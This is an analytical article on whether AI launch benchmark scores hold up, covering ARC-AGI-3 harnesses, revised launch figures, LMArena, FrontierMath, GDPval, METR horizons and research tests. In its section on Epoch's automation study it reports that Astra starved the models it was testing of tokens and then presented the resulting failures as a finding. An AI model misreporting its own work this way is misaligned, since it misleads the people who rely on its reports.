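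The Standard harness has the advantage of being the same for everyone. Each company's adapter is different, so a ranking by adapter scores partly reflects the skill of the companies' engineers. Outsiders can also read the notes that a model carries forward in the Standard harness, but they can't see what OpenAI's adapter preserves.

ARC Prize's view that a future AGI should manage with the plain interface is bolder. One argument for it is that deciding what to write down is part of intelligence, and a system that can handle anything should be able to work around a poor memory. But we don't usually demand this of people. Someone with severe amnesia might fail these games and still be highly intelligent, and ARC Prize has no scores for people who had to play from notes alone.

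The adapter score is therefore the fairer measure of whether Astra can learn unfamiliar games as efficiently as a person. The Standard score is better for comparing companies, and it shows that Astra still depends heavily on having the right kind of memory. Anyone who cites Astra's "human parity" as evidence of AGI should at least say that it needed the adapter to reach it.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

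In March 2026, the highest score by a leading model on the hidden games was 0.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6. A few weeks later, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 of their recorded games and found that the models often noticed what a button did without working out the rule behind it. They also mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris and Breakout. Opus 4.7 once won a level by acting on a wrong theory of the game, applied the same theory to the next level and never recovered.

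ARC Prize attributed this to the models, but OpenAI's later findings suggest that the harness was partly the cause. A model that loses its reasoning after every move will naturally have trouble applying what it learned on one level to the next.

The Standard harness has changed since March. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced that the instructions would explicitly invite models to keep notes. ARC Prize did not retest the six earlier models because retesting them would have cost about $40,000. The new wording can't have helped much, since Opus 4.8 set the record with only 1.5%.

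Independent developers were getting nearly perfect scores on the public games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists harnesses that scored 99.0% on July 15, 99.9% on July 19 and 100% on July 29. In most of the best ones, the model writes a program that imitates the game, checks the program against everything that has happened so far, and tries out plans in it before making a real move. Only real moves count, so this saves many actions. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, used this method to reach about 99% with two Claude models and 95% with Sol, whose official score on the same games was 13.3%.

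These results show that July's models could solve the games with the right software around them, but not that the software would work on games its designers hadn't seen. The developers reported the scores themselves, and Zeng and colleagues reran the weaker games with a different model or a higher setting and kept the better score. To show how little a public score can mean, ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% by replaying human moves.

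On the hidden games, the other companies caught up with Astra within about two months. ARC Prize's *Results* gives one ARC-AGI-3 score for each release and doesn't say which harness produced it. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, supplies most of the missing information:

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
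| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | – | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Faisal doesn't say which harness was used for Gemini 4 Carbon's 99.1% or Fable 5.2's 97.7%. But he reports that the highest Standard score of any model is Fable 5.2's 81.2%, so both figures must come from adapters.

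The ranking depends on the harness. GPT-6.2 Astra is first with an adapter, while Fable 5.2 leads by almost 11 points in the Standard harness. The benchmark is saturated when models use adapters, but the Standard version still separates the best models. OpenAI improved by a modest 7.6 points on the Standard version between September and November.

Such fast progress could have come from models that are better at learning in general, from training on large numbers of similar games, or from both. ARC Prize worried about the second possibility from the start. It believes companies had, deliberately or not, trained models on puzzles like those in its two earlier tests. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used the tests' colour code in its reasoning without being told it. OpenAI's assurance that its two harness settings weren't aimed at the benchmark doesn't cover Astra's training.

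ARC Prize checks for overfitting by comparing scores on the public and hidden games, since an unexpected change in the gap can be a warning sign. This check is of little use once a model scores nearly 100% on both.

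## Do launch scores hold up when outsiders check them?

Outsiders who have rerun launch tests under similar conditions have mostly got scores close to the company's. The best-known failures came from what a company compared its score with, or from its use of a model or method that ordinary customers didn't have. Astra's launch was unusual because OpenAI changed some of the figures after publishing them.

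### Astra's changing figures

OpenAI published the Astra launch post shortly after 2 p.m. on September 3, withdrew it, and republished it later that afternoon. The company said it could not disclose the reason, but that the reason was unrelated to the scores. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies and found that five of the roughly 40 tests in the tables had changed. The table below shows the largest changes, with figures from a later copy of OpenAI's post in the last column.

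| Test and model | 2:23 p.m. | About 5:20 p.m. | Next day | Later copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83% |
| ExploitBench (recent flaws), GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |

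Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it has 43 problems, two of them public. That leaves 41 for scoring, so each is worth about 2.4 percentage points. Fable 5.1's score went from 36 problems solved to 32, then 34, then back to 36. Astra's score stayed at 97.6%, or 40 problems solved. At 5:20 p.m., the post showed Astra leading Fable 5.1 by almost 20 points, twice its lead in the first and last copies.

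OpenAI told Forlini that results on most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the saved version of the model, the testing software and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates. Such variation could explain a difference of four problems out of 41. It is a less convincing explanation for the hallucination rate, which a change of 2.2 points cut in half.

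Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, suspected "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test under different conditions to get the highest score. They said a company could do this very quickly and that it helped with marketing. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the changes, because the checkpoint, computing budget, harness and grading are typically still changing in the last days before a launch. He wanted companies to say what changed in the test whenever they revise a score.

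The changes fit Chen's explanation better than a plan to make Astra look better. Raising Sol's ExploitBench score made Astra's improvement look smaller, and OpenAI considered reversing that change only because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. Two Anthropic models' scores on HealthBench Professional, a medical test, also rose by between one and two points, and those increases stayed in place. Of the changes Forlini found after publication, the only lasting one in Astra's favour was a rise from 57.7% to 57.9% in coding. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score had also risen, from 98.6% in the draft sent to reporters to 99.9%, but ARC Prize had measured both figures, at different effort settings. Still, OpenAI did not announce the revisions, and readers would not have known about them if Forlini hadn't checked the archive.

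Reuel and Hardy's other complaint, which is harder to answer, was that the system card gave "barely any details" about the hallucination test, not even the number of questions. Hallucinations take up about one page in the contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). According to the launch post, Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misstate its own capabilities, which matches the figures of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol. The test therefore probably covers false claims about what the model can do, not false statements in general.

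### What Artificial Analysis found

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, also publishes a hallucination rate, which measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer to a factual question. Astra's rate was 51%, a big improvement on Sol's 92%. OpenAI's 4.2% measures something different, so the two figures for Astra don't contradict each other.

The company's main ranking, the Intelligence Index, combines about ten tests. Astra scored 61 on launch day, the same as Sol and five points behind Fable 5.1, TNW reported. It also came behind Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. According to the original summary, preserved in OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*, Astra used fewer tokens than Sol "for similar performance", but its higher prices outweighed the saving. Vals AI, another independent tester, found no major advance either, according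 to the French trade magazine LeMagIT.

These results don't support OpenAI's description of Astra as the world's most intelligent model. OpenAI did include them in its launch table, where Astra scored 61.2, Sol 60.9 and Fable 5.1 65.7. It was less forthcoming about coding, calling Astra "the best model for software engineering to date" in the post but leaving Fable 5.1's score on Artificial Analysis' coding index blank. Fable 5.1 led that index with 70, and Astra scored 67.

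The ranking changed within a week. Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt the index on September 4 and doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers from 20% to 40%, to make it harder for companies to game. Astra was now four points ahead of Sol but still behind Fable 5.1. A few days later, Artificial Analysis revised the index again. Astra and Fable 5.1 tied for first place with 53, and Sol had 47. (The scores are lower because the tests are harder, so 53 on the new index is not a decline from 61.)

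Neither Astra nor Sol had changed. TNW had listed four tests on which Astra did worse than Sol at launch, covering professional tasks, banking support, scientific programming and long documents. The September revisions replaced the banking test, and the next full version of the index, on October 27, dropped the other three. Artificial Analysis had been planning the new version for months and had held back changes to keep the index stable during a run of launches, which makes it less likely that it adjusted the index to put the newest model on top. Astra also did better as the share of private tests rose, whereas one would expect it to do worse if OpenAI had trained it on the public ones.

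The lost test of professional tasks matters for the claim about AGI. It was an adaptation of GDPval, the OpenAI benchmark of valuable work that the launch post had left out. Artificial Analysis found Astra about 45 Elo points below Sol. Elo is a rating system borrowed from chess, and on its usual scale this gap means that graders would prefer Sol's work about 56% of the time:

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-45/400}} \approx 0.56$$

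Astra took 24 turns per task on average, while Sol took 45 and Fable 5.1 took 60, so Astra may have stopped too early. On a different test of long office projects, Astra beat Sol by about 90 points.

By October 27, according to Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 and Astra had 57. OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, narrowed the gap with Anthropic's best model. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), from November 17, puts it five points above the original Astra and behind only Claude Fable 5.2. The new OpenAI model did particularly well in science but was no better than the original Astra on the coding index.

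OpenAI did better on Epoch AI's index, where Astra ranked first with 166, ahead of Fable 5.1 with 164 and Sol with 162, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra set a record in mathematics but was three points behind Fable 5.1 in software engineering. The claim that Astra was "most intelligent" was therefore defensible on Epoch's index but wrong on another, depending on how much weight each gave to mathematics, coding and office work.

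### GPT-4 and the bar exam

In March 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score "around the top 10% of test takers". It scored 298 out of 400, well above the pass mark in every American state that uses that version of the exam, but outsiders disputed the percentile.

Eric Martínez, in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), traced the figure to people who took the exam in Illinois in February. Most new law graduates take it in July, and many of those who sit it in February have already failed once. They score much lower than the July group, so the same 298 points look better beside them. Martínez estimated what the score would be worth against other groups:

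| Compared with | Overall percentile | Percentile on the essays |
|---|---|---|
| February test takers | About 90th | – |
| July test takers | Below 69th | About 48th |
| First-time test takers | About 62nd | About 42nd |
| People who passed | About 48th | About 15th |

The last row is closest to what people mean by "expert", since it compares GPT-4 with people who went on to qualify as lawyers. GPT-4 was about average among them overall but near the bottom at writing, which is a larger part of legal work than answering multiple-choice questions. Martínez also doubted the essay scores because the graders hadn't followed the official procedure.

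He did reproduce GPT-4's score on the multiple-choice part. The model could pass the exam, and its predecessor had scored in around the bottom 10%, so OpenAI had a good result to announce even without the inflated percentile.

### Gemini Ultra and MMLU

In December 2023, Google said Gemini Ultra was the first model to beat human experts on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects from law to physics. Google's chart compared Gemini's 90.0% with GPT-4's 86.4%, but the two scores came from different testing methods.

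GPT-4 had seen five example questions with answers and then answered each new question once. Gemini Ultra reasoned through each question 32 times. If enough of its attempts agreed, Google counted the most common answer, and otherwise it used the answer the model gave without this sampling. Google's technical report has the results for both models with both methods:

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
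|---|---|---|
| 32 attempts | 90.0% | 87.3% |
| Five examples, one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% |

Gemini Ultra scored 2.7 points above GPT-4 when each model had 32 attempts at a question, and 2.7 points below it when each had one. Google labelled the methods in small print, and allowing 32 attempts is fair if rivals get them too. But a customer who asked a question once would have had no reason to prefer Gemini. Within a week, Microsoft researchers had raised GPT-4's score to 90.1% with more elaborate prompting.

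The claim that Gemini outperformed human experts was even weaker. No group of experts had taken the whole test. The benchmark's creators estimated the experts' score of 89.8%, using the scores of very good exam candidates where they could find them and educated guesses elsewhere. Even if the estimate was right, Gemini's lead of 0.2 points was too small to mean much.

### o3 before and after its release

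When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, its head of research, Mark Chen, said the model could solve more than 25% of FrontierMath with "aggressive test-time compute settings", which let it do a great deal of computation before answering. Other models could solve about 2%. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reported that Epoch published its own result of around 10% two days after the release.

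The two tests used different sets of problems, and OpenAI may also have used a more powerful harness or more computing than Epoch did. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists 180 problems in an earlier version and 290 in a later one. BusinessGhana pointed out that OpenAI's December chart had also shown a lower score, which matched Epoch's, but most people remembered the 25%.

The change was clearer on ARC-AGI-1, the first of the ARC puzzle tests, because ARC Prize had tested the December model itself. That model scored 76% within ARC Prize's computing limit and 88% without a limit. The released o3 scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium, according to The Decoder. OpenAI confirmed that this was a different model from the December one. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released version for cost, speed and everyday use, Candid.Technology reported.

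Changing the model for release was sensible, since few customers would have wanted to pay for the December settings. But OpenAI used one name for both models, so people naturally assumed that the famous scores came from the o3 they could use. This objection doesn't apply to Tyler Cowen's declaration that o3 was AGI, since he was judging the version released in April.

FrontierMath's second problem was that OpenAI had paid for it and many of the question contributors didn't know. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to the questions and solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was still preparing to hold back. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement and got it only shortly before the o3 announcement. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not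 to train models on the problems.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke that agreement, but Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in the FrontierMath results, and called its own late disclosure a mistake. Better evidence came a year later, when Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 5 of the 28 problems that OpenAI had access to (18%) and 10 of the 20 that Epoch had withheld (50%). If OpenAI had trained the model on the answers, it should have done better on the problems OpenAI had access to. The withheld problems may have been easier, and the numbers are small, but they don't support the suspicion of cheating.

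The benchmark also contained errors, and in June 2026 Epoch corrected or removed 42% of the problems. Some of the corrections were probably minor, but a model could have lost points for correctly answering a faulty question. Small differences between the older FrontierMath scores therefore mean little, although the errors can't account for all of the difference between 25% and 10%.

### Llama 4 on LMArena

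LMArena is a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, and the votes determine an Elo ranking. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a second-place score of 1417 for Maverick, one of the new models. Meta disclosed in the small print that the score was for an "experimental chat version". It had tuned this version for conversation, and the answers were long and cheerful, with plenty of emojis. Developers who downloaded Maverick got a different model, which came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

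OpenAI tested an earlier form of the o3 it released, whereas Meta tested a version suited to one leaderboard and never offered that version for download. LMArena said Meta had misread its policy, and changed its own rules. Meta denied artificially boosting its scores, but its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said the company had "fudged" the results, as Forlini recalled in her article on Astra.

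Singh, Nan and colleagues, in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), found that the problem went beyond one model. LMArena let some companies test many versions in private and publish only the score they liked. Meta had tested 27 in the run-up to Llama 4. This helps even if the versions are all equally good. Votes are partly a matter of luck, and if the random error in each score has a standard deviation of σ, the best of 27 will on average be too high by about

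$$E[\max] \approx 2.0\,\sigma$$

With an error of 10 points, a company would gain about 20 points by picking the highest scorer. New votes after the release would gradually remove this advantage, but the launch post would already be out.

The researchers also found that large companies received far more of the site's data on what voters like, which they could use to train their models. LMArena disputed some of the figures and argued that testing several versions helps companies learn which one people prefer. That argument is a fair defence of private testing, but not of keeping the losing scores secret. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, but LMArena had released enough of its voting records for others to check much of the analysis.

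### Ten Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps a list of them online. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice president of OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and made progress on 11 more.

GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that he marked a problem "open" on his site when he personally knew of no solution. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the episode embarrassing. Weil deleted the post. Sébastien Bubeck, who had led the *Sparks* paper at Microsoft and now worked at OpenAI, had also celebrated the results. He deleted his post too and said he had not meant to mislead anyone.

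A few days before, Bubeck had correctly described an earlier find of this kind as a superhuman feat of literature search. Finding a forgotten proof that uses different terminology, sometimes in another language, is hard and saves mathematicians a lot of time. Describing the new finds the same way would have been good advertising for GPT-5. Outsiders corrected the false claim within hours because the papers were public and the person who knew the list best was on the same website.

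AI systems have since solved several problems that really were open. To measure this systematically, Bloom helped Epoch build a benchmark, described in Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, on which a model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof. Bloom chose 68 conjectures for their interest and difficulty from 652 that were open in August 2026. Astra solved two of them (3%) with a budget of $300 per problem. This is low for a test score, but each solution is new mathematics, and the format rules out a repeat of October 2025 because citing an old paper earns no credit.

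### Scores that held up

These cases became famous because something went wrong, so they say little about how often launch scores fail. Nobody seems to have counted across the industry. Two tests in the Astra launch post allow a small check, since Artificial Analysis ran them as well:

| Test | Model | OpenAI's launch post | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 59.1% |
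| | Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | 52.0% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 52.6% | 49.0% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | 39.9% |
| AutomationBench, tasks fully completed | GPT-6 Astra | 41.4% | 41.6% |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.4% | 32.1% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 28.3% |

Terminal-Bench tests difficult jobs that a model does by typing commands into a computer, and AutomationBench tests office workflows across several applications. The scores in each of the seven pairs differ by at most four points, and the order of the models is the same in both columns. OpenAI's own figures were slightly less favourable to Astra than the outsiders' figures. The AutomationBench result is especially reassuring because Artificial Analysis used 657 tasks that Zapier, the company behind the benchmark, keeps private.

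ARC Prize also confirmed Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, but only with the harness that preserved the model's memory. Even in disputed cases, the basic measurement was often right. Martínez reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice score, Google's 90% was correct for the method it used, and Epoch's result for o3 matched the lower of OpenAI's two figures. Launch scores on public tests therefore seem fairly trustworthy, though the comparisons printed beside them warrant more suspicion.

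OpenAI built about a quarter of the tests in the Astra tables for its own use, including the hallucination test and most of the alignment tests. Outsiders can't check those scores until OpenAI shares the questions or lets someone else run the tests.

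## Does beating experts on tests make a model an expert at work?

A model's test score at launch can be accurate without showing that the model could do an expert's job. Researchers have compared models with experts on exam questions, single pieces of work, whole paid projects and tasks of known length. Models do far better on exams than on projects, though they have improved quickly at both. In mathematics, they have solved problems that no human expert had been able to solve.

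### Exam questions

GPQA is the best-known test of "PhD-level" knowledge, the standard that Altman claimed for GPT-5. It consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists. Other people who had a doctorate in the same field as the question, or were working towards one, got about 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, although they could search the web and spent an average of more than half an hour on each question.

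GPQA Diamond is a subset of 198 questions, mostly ones that both experts answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong. This selection removed many faulty questions, but it also means those experts' scores on the subset can't serve as a baseline, because a question usually got in only if they had answered it correctly. Even so, Astra's 96.0% is far above the 65% that experts scored on the full set, which supports the claim that the best models beat people with doctorates at questions like these. The benchmark can't show much beyond that, because the six models in OpenAI's table differ by only about seven questions from best to worst, and very little of a biologist's work is answering multiple-choice questions.

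Humanity's Last Exam collected questions from specialists in many subjects and discarded those that the leading models of the time could answer. Early models were therefore bound to score badly, however they compared with people. Astra has the highest score of six models on GPQA Diamond but the lowest of four on Humanity's Last Exam, so a model's ranking can differ even between exams.

### Single pieces of work

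OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on work tasks instead of exam questions. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. From each sector, it includes the mainly computer-based occupations with the highest total pay, for 44 occupations in all. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned real work into 1,320 tasks. A typical task comes with reference files, requires something like a spreadsheet or a slide deck, and would take an expert about seven hours.

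For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared a model's work with an expert's, without labels. Each comparison took more than an hour. They judged the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be as good as the expert's or better in 47.6% of cases. Some graders may have guessed which files came from a model, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

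A result of 47.6% is close to parity, although it counts ties in the model's favour. Two human graders agreed only 71% of the time, which suggests that many decisions were close or came down to taste. Some of the models' failures had more to do with unchecked output than with missing knowledge. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. A prompt telling the model to check its work got rid of them, and with that prompt graders preferred its work five percentage points more often.

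The bigger limitation is that GDPval gives the model everything it needs in one brief and asks for one answer. In an office, much of an expert's skill goes into finding out what the client wants, which facts are missing and whom to ask. Models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the context from the brief. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review of GDPval and two similar benchmarks for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) expected models that improved on the benchmarks to be more useful in practice too. But they concluded that the tasks were too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a profession.

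Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object to the choice of occupations. They think a test of the best models should cover the fields where such models matter most, not those with the largest share of GDP. Their alternative, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on it in November 2026, but they still called the model bad at software engineering, which would matter more than the overall ranking to an employer hiring a programmer.

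OpenAI's launch table for the original Astra doesn't include a GDPval score. It reports internal tests instead, such as a set of design tasks on which Astra scored 50.0%, with no score for human designers. That figure isn't comparable with the 47.6% from 2025. The closest substitute for a GDPval score is Artificial Analysis's adaptation of the test, on which Astra scored lower than its predecessor.

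### Whole projects

In October 2025, the best model was near parity with professionals on GDPval, but the best AI agent could complete only 2.5% of the projects in another test based on paid work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used 240 freelance projects, including product designs, animations, floor plans and data analysis. Most came from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork, who sold the researchers the brief, the input files and their own finished work. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200, and a few had taken more than 100 hours.

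Human judges compare the agent's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's as the commissioned work. The "automation rate" is the share of projects that pass. The judges agree more than 94% of the time, probably because it is easier to recognise a failed project than to choose the better of two decent reports. The work also suits language models less well than GDPval's tasks do, since much of it is visual or audio and the average project takes 29 hours.

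Progress since then has been fast. Less than eight months after the index came out, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, or about 38 of 240 projects. The Decoder reported 16.1%. Anthropic has since released two newer versions of Fable, so the best current model would probably do better.

Part of the increase comes from a better harness. Each agent now gets a computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent criticises its work until the work is satisfactory or the budget runs out. The budget per project is $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models, both less than the median freelancer's price.

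The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human judges with an AI agent. It adjusted the AI judge to match human verdicts on older models, then used it on two newer ones:

| Model | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

In one project, a client wanted a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures. A judge has to open the 3D file in the right program to notice these flaws, and current agents often can't operate such programs well enough. The AI judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it could help track progress.

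The human standard is demanding. The index compares every agent's work with work that a freelancer had already delivered and then chose to sell as a sample, so the freelancers score 100% by definition. A second group of freelancers given the same briefs would fail some of them too. The index also excludes projects that require talking to the client, so an agent can't show a draft and ask for corrections, as a freelancer normally would. Fable 5's automation rate of 15.8% therefore doesn't mean that it has 15.8% of a professional's ability.

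Epoch AI tested models on its own employees' work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that Fable 5.1 and Astra each met 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee. The paper still counted this as failure, because a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back on every task. In a pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens to finish, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

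Epoch now partly automates one of the tasks, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable one at the first attempt most of the time. Hong and colleagues also removed that task from the test for this reason. The remaining tasks are therefore harder on average, and a flat score on later versions of the test could hide real progress. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others, and none met the employee standard.

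### Time horizons

METR compares tasks by a single measure, the time they take a skilled person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals with about five years' relevant experience and times them on more than 100 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

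$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and *β* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the best systems' horizons at about two hours for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, which makes *β* about 0.88. The curve then predicts a 23% chance of success on an eight-hour task. For 99% reliability, the task would have to take a person no more than about 40 seconds.

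That last figure is an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. But the calculation shows how much a headline about "two-hour tasks" depends on accepting failure half the time.

METR's tasks are too short for the best models. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Even a 16-hour horizon would not mean that a model could replace an experienced employee for two days, because the people METR times are new to each task, and someone who knows the project would often be quicker. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole.

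Outside software, the time a task takes a person may be a poor guide to how hard it is for an AI agent. The Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on Remote Labor Index projects that had taken people longer. A musician can quickly transcribe a piece of music that a current agent can't, yet the same agent can finish in minutes digital art that would take a person hours. A time horizon measured on coding tasks therefore can't support a claim about every field.

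### How small errors add up

Simple arithmetic explains part of the gap between exams and projects. Suppose a job has 20 steps, a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and one mistake ruins the job. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of finishing is:

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

A model that would get an excellent mark in a 20-question exam therefore fails this job almost two times in three.

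Real mistakes are often not independent. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In the extreme case, a model that got every step wrong in 5% of jobs and every step right in the others would be right on 95% of steps and would also finish 95% of jobs.

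Mistakes can also be corrected. Suppose something checks each step, catches a fraction *c* of the mistakes and raises no false alarms, and the model gets one more try with the same 95% chance. The chance of getting a step right rises to 0.95 + 0.05 × *c* × 0.95, and the chance of finishing the job rises much more:

| How the mistakes behave | Chance of finishing 20 steps |
|---|---|
| Independent, with no checks | 36% |
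| Independent, with four in five caught and retried once | 79% |
| Independent, with all caught and retried once | 95% |
| All in the same 5% of jobs | 95% |

The critic in the Remote Labor Index harness works this way, and so does a programmer who runs the tests after each change. But a checker helps only if it can detect the mistake. The AI judge that missed the malformed bathroom would have caught few of the errors that mattered, and Astra didn't detect the fault in its own experiment.

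### Proofs of open problems

In mathematics, a computer can check every step of a proof. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof, which he had found with Claude, was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, the language Epoch's Erdős benchmark also uses. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both it and a 76,000-line version with his own computer checks.

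This proof is much stronger evidence of expertise than any exam score. Claude could not have memorised the answer, because mathematicians had tried for more than 150 years and no one had found it. The proof also needed an enormous number of steps, any of which could have been wrong. If "expert-level" means being able to do what experts do, the term understates Claude's ability to prove theorems.

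People still contributed a good deal. Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Checking 17 million lines overnight was possible only because other people had built Lean and its library of established mathematics. The result shows what Claude can do with an expert mathematician, but not how far it would have got with someone who knew no number theory.

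Other results make it harder to dismiss the proof as a single lucky success. Besides its work on small gaps between primes, Astra improved a term that had stood for more than 80 years in a bound on unusually large gaps. OpenAI published the proofs with an abridged version of the model's reasoning. People had done much of the earlier work on small gaps, including Julia Stadlmann, who had recently lowered the small-gap bound from 246 to 240. In physics, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 solved two open theoretical problems.

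News reports cover the problems that models solve but rarely the ones they fail to solve. Astra solved two of the 68 Erdős conjectures on Epoch's list. Most professional mathematicians would be delighted to do the same, so a low success rate doesn't count against the model's expertise. But mathematics is an unusually favourable field for models, because a failed proof wastes only computing time.

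### Choosing what to try

An expert researcher also has to decide which experiments are worth running. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight AI research problems. The model designed each experiment and interpreted the result, while the same separate coding agent did the programming every time. The researchers gave 24 human experts the same agent and the same 40 hours on a powerful chip, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the baseline.

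One test measured how much computing experts and models needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing and the model needed 20, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much per run. The comparison was demanding for the model, because it compared the model's average over six runs with the best result from at least two people. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight problems, but leaving that problem out for everyone hardly changed the result.

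Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems that give quick feedback and are easy to score, and they supplied the research question. Both conditions help a model that can work by trial and error. Opus 5.5 had similar advantages in another test. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026), it had up to 12 hours to improve working scientific programs, and it beat the experts' versions on 86 of 100 tasks.

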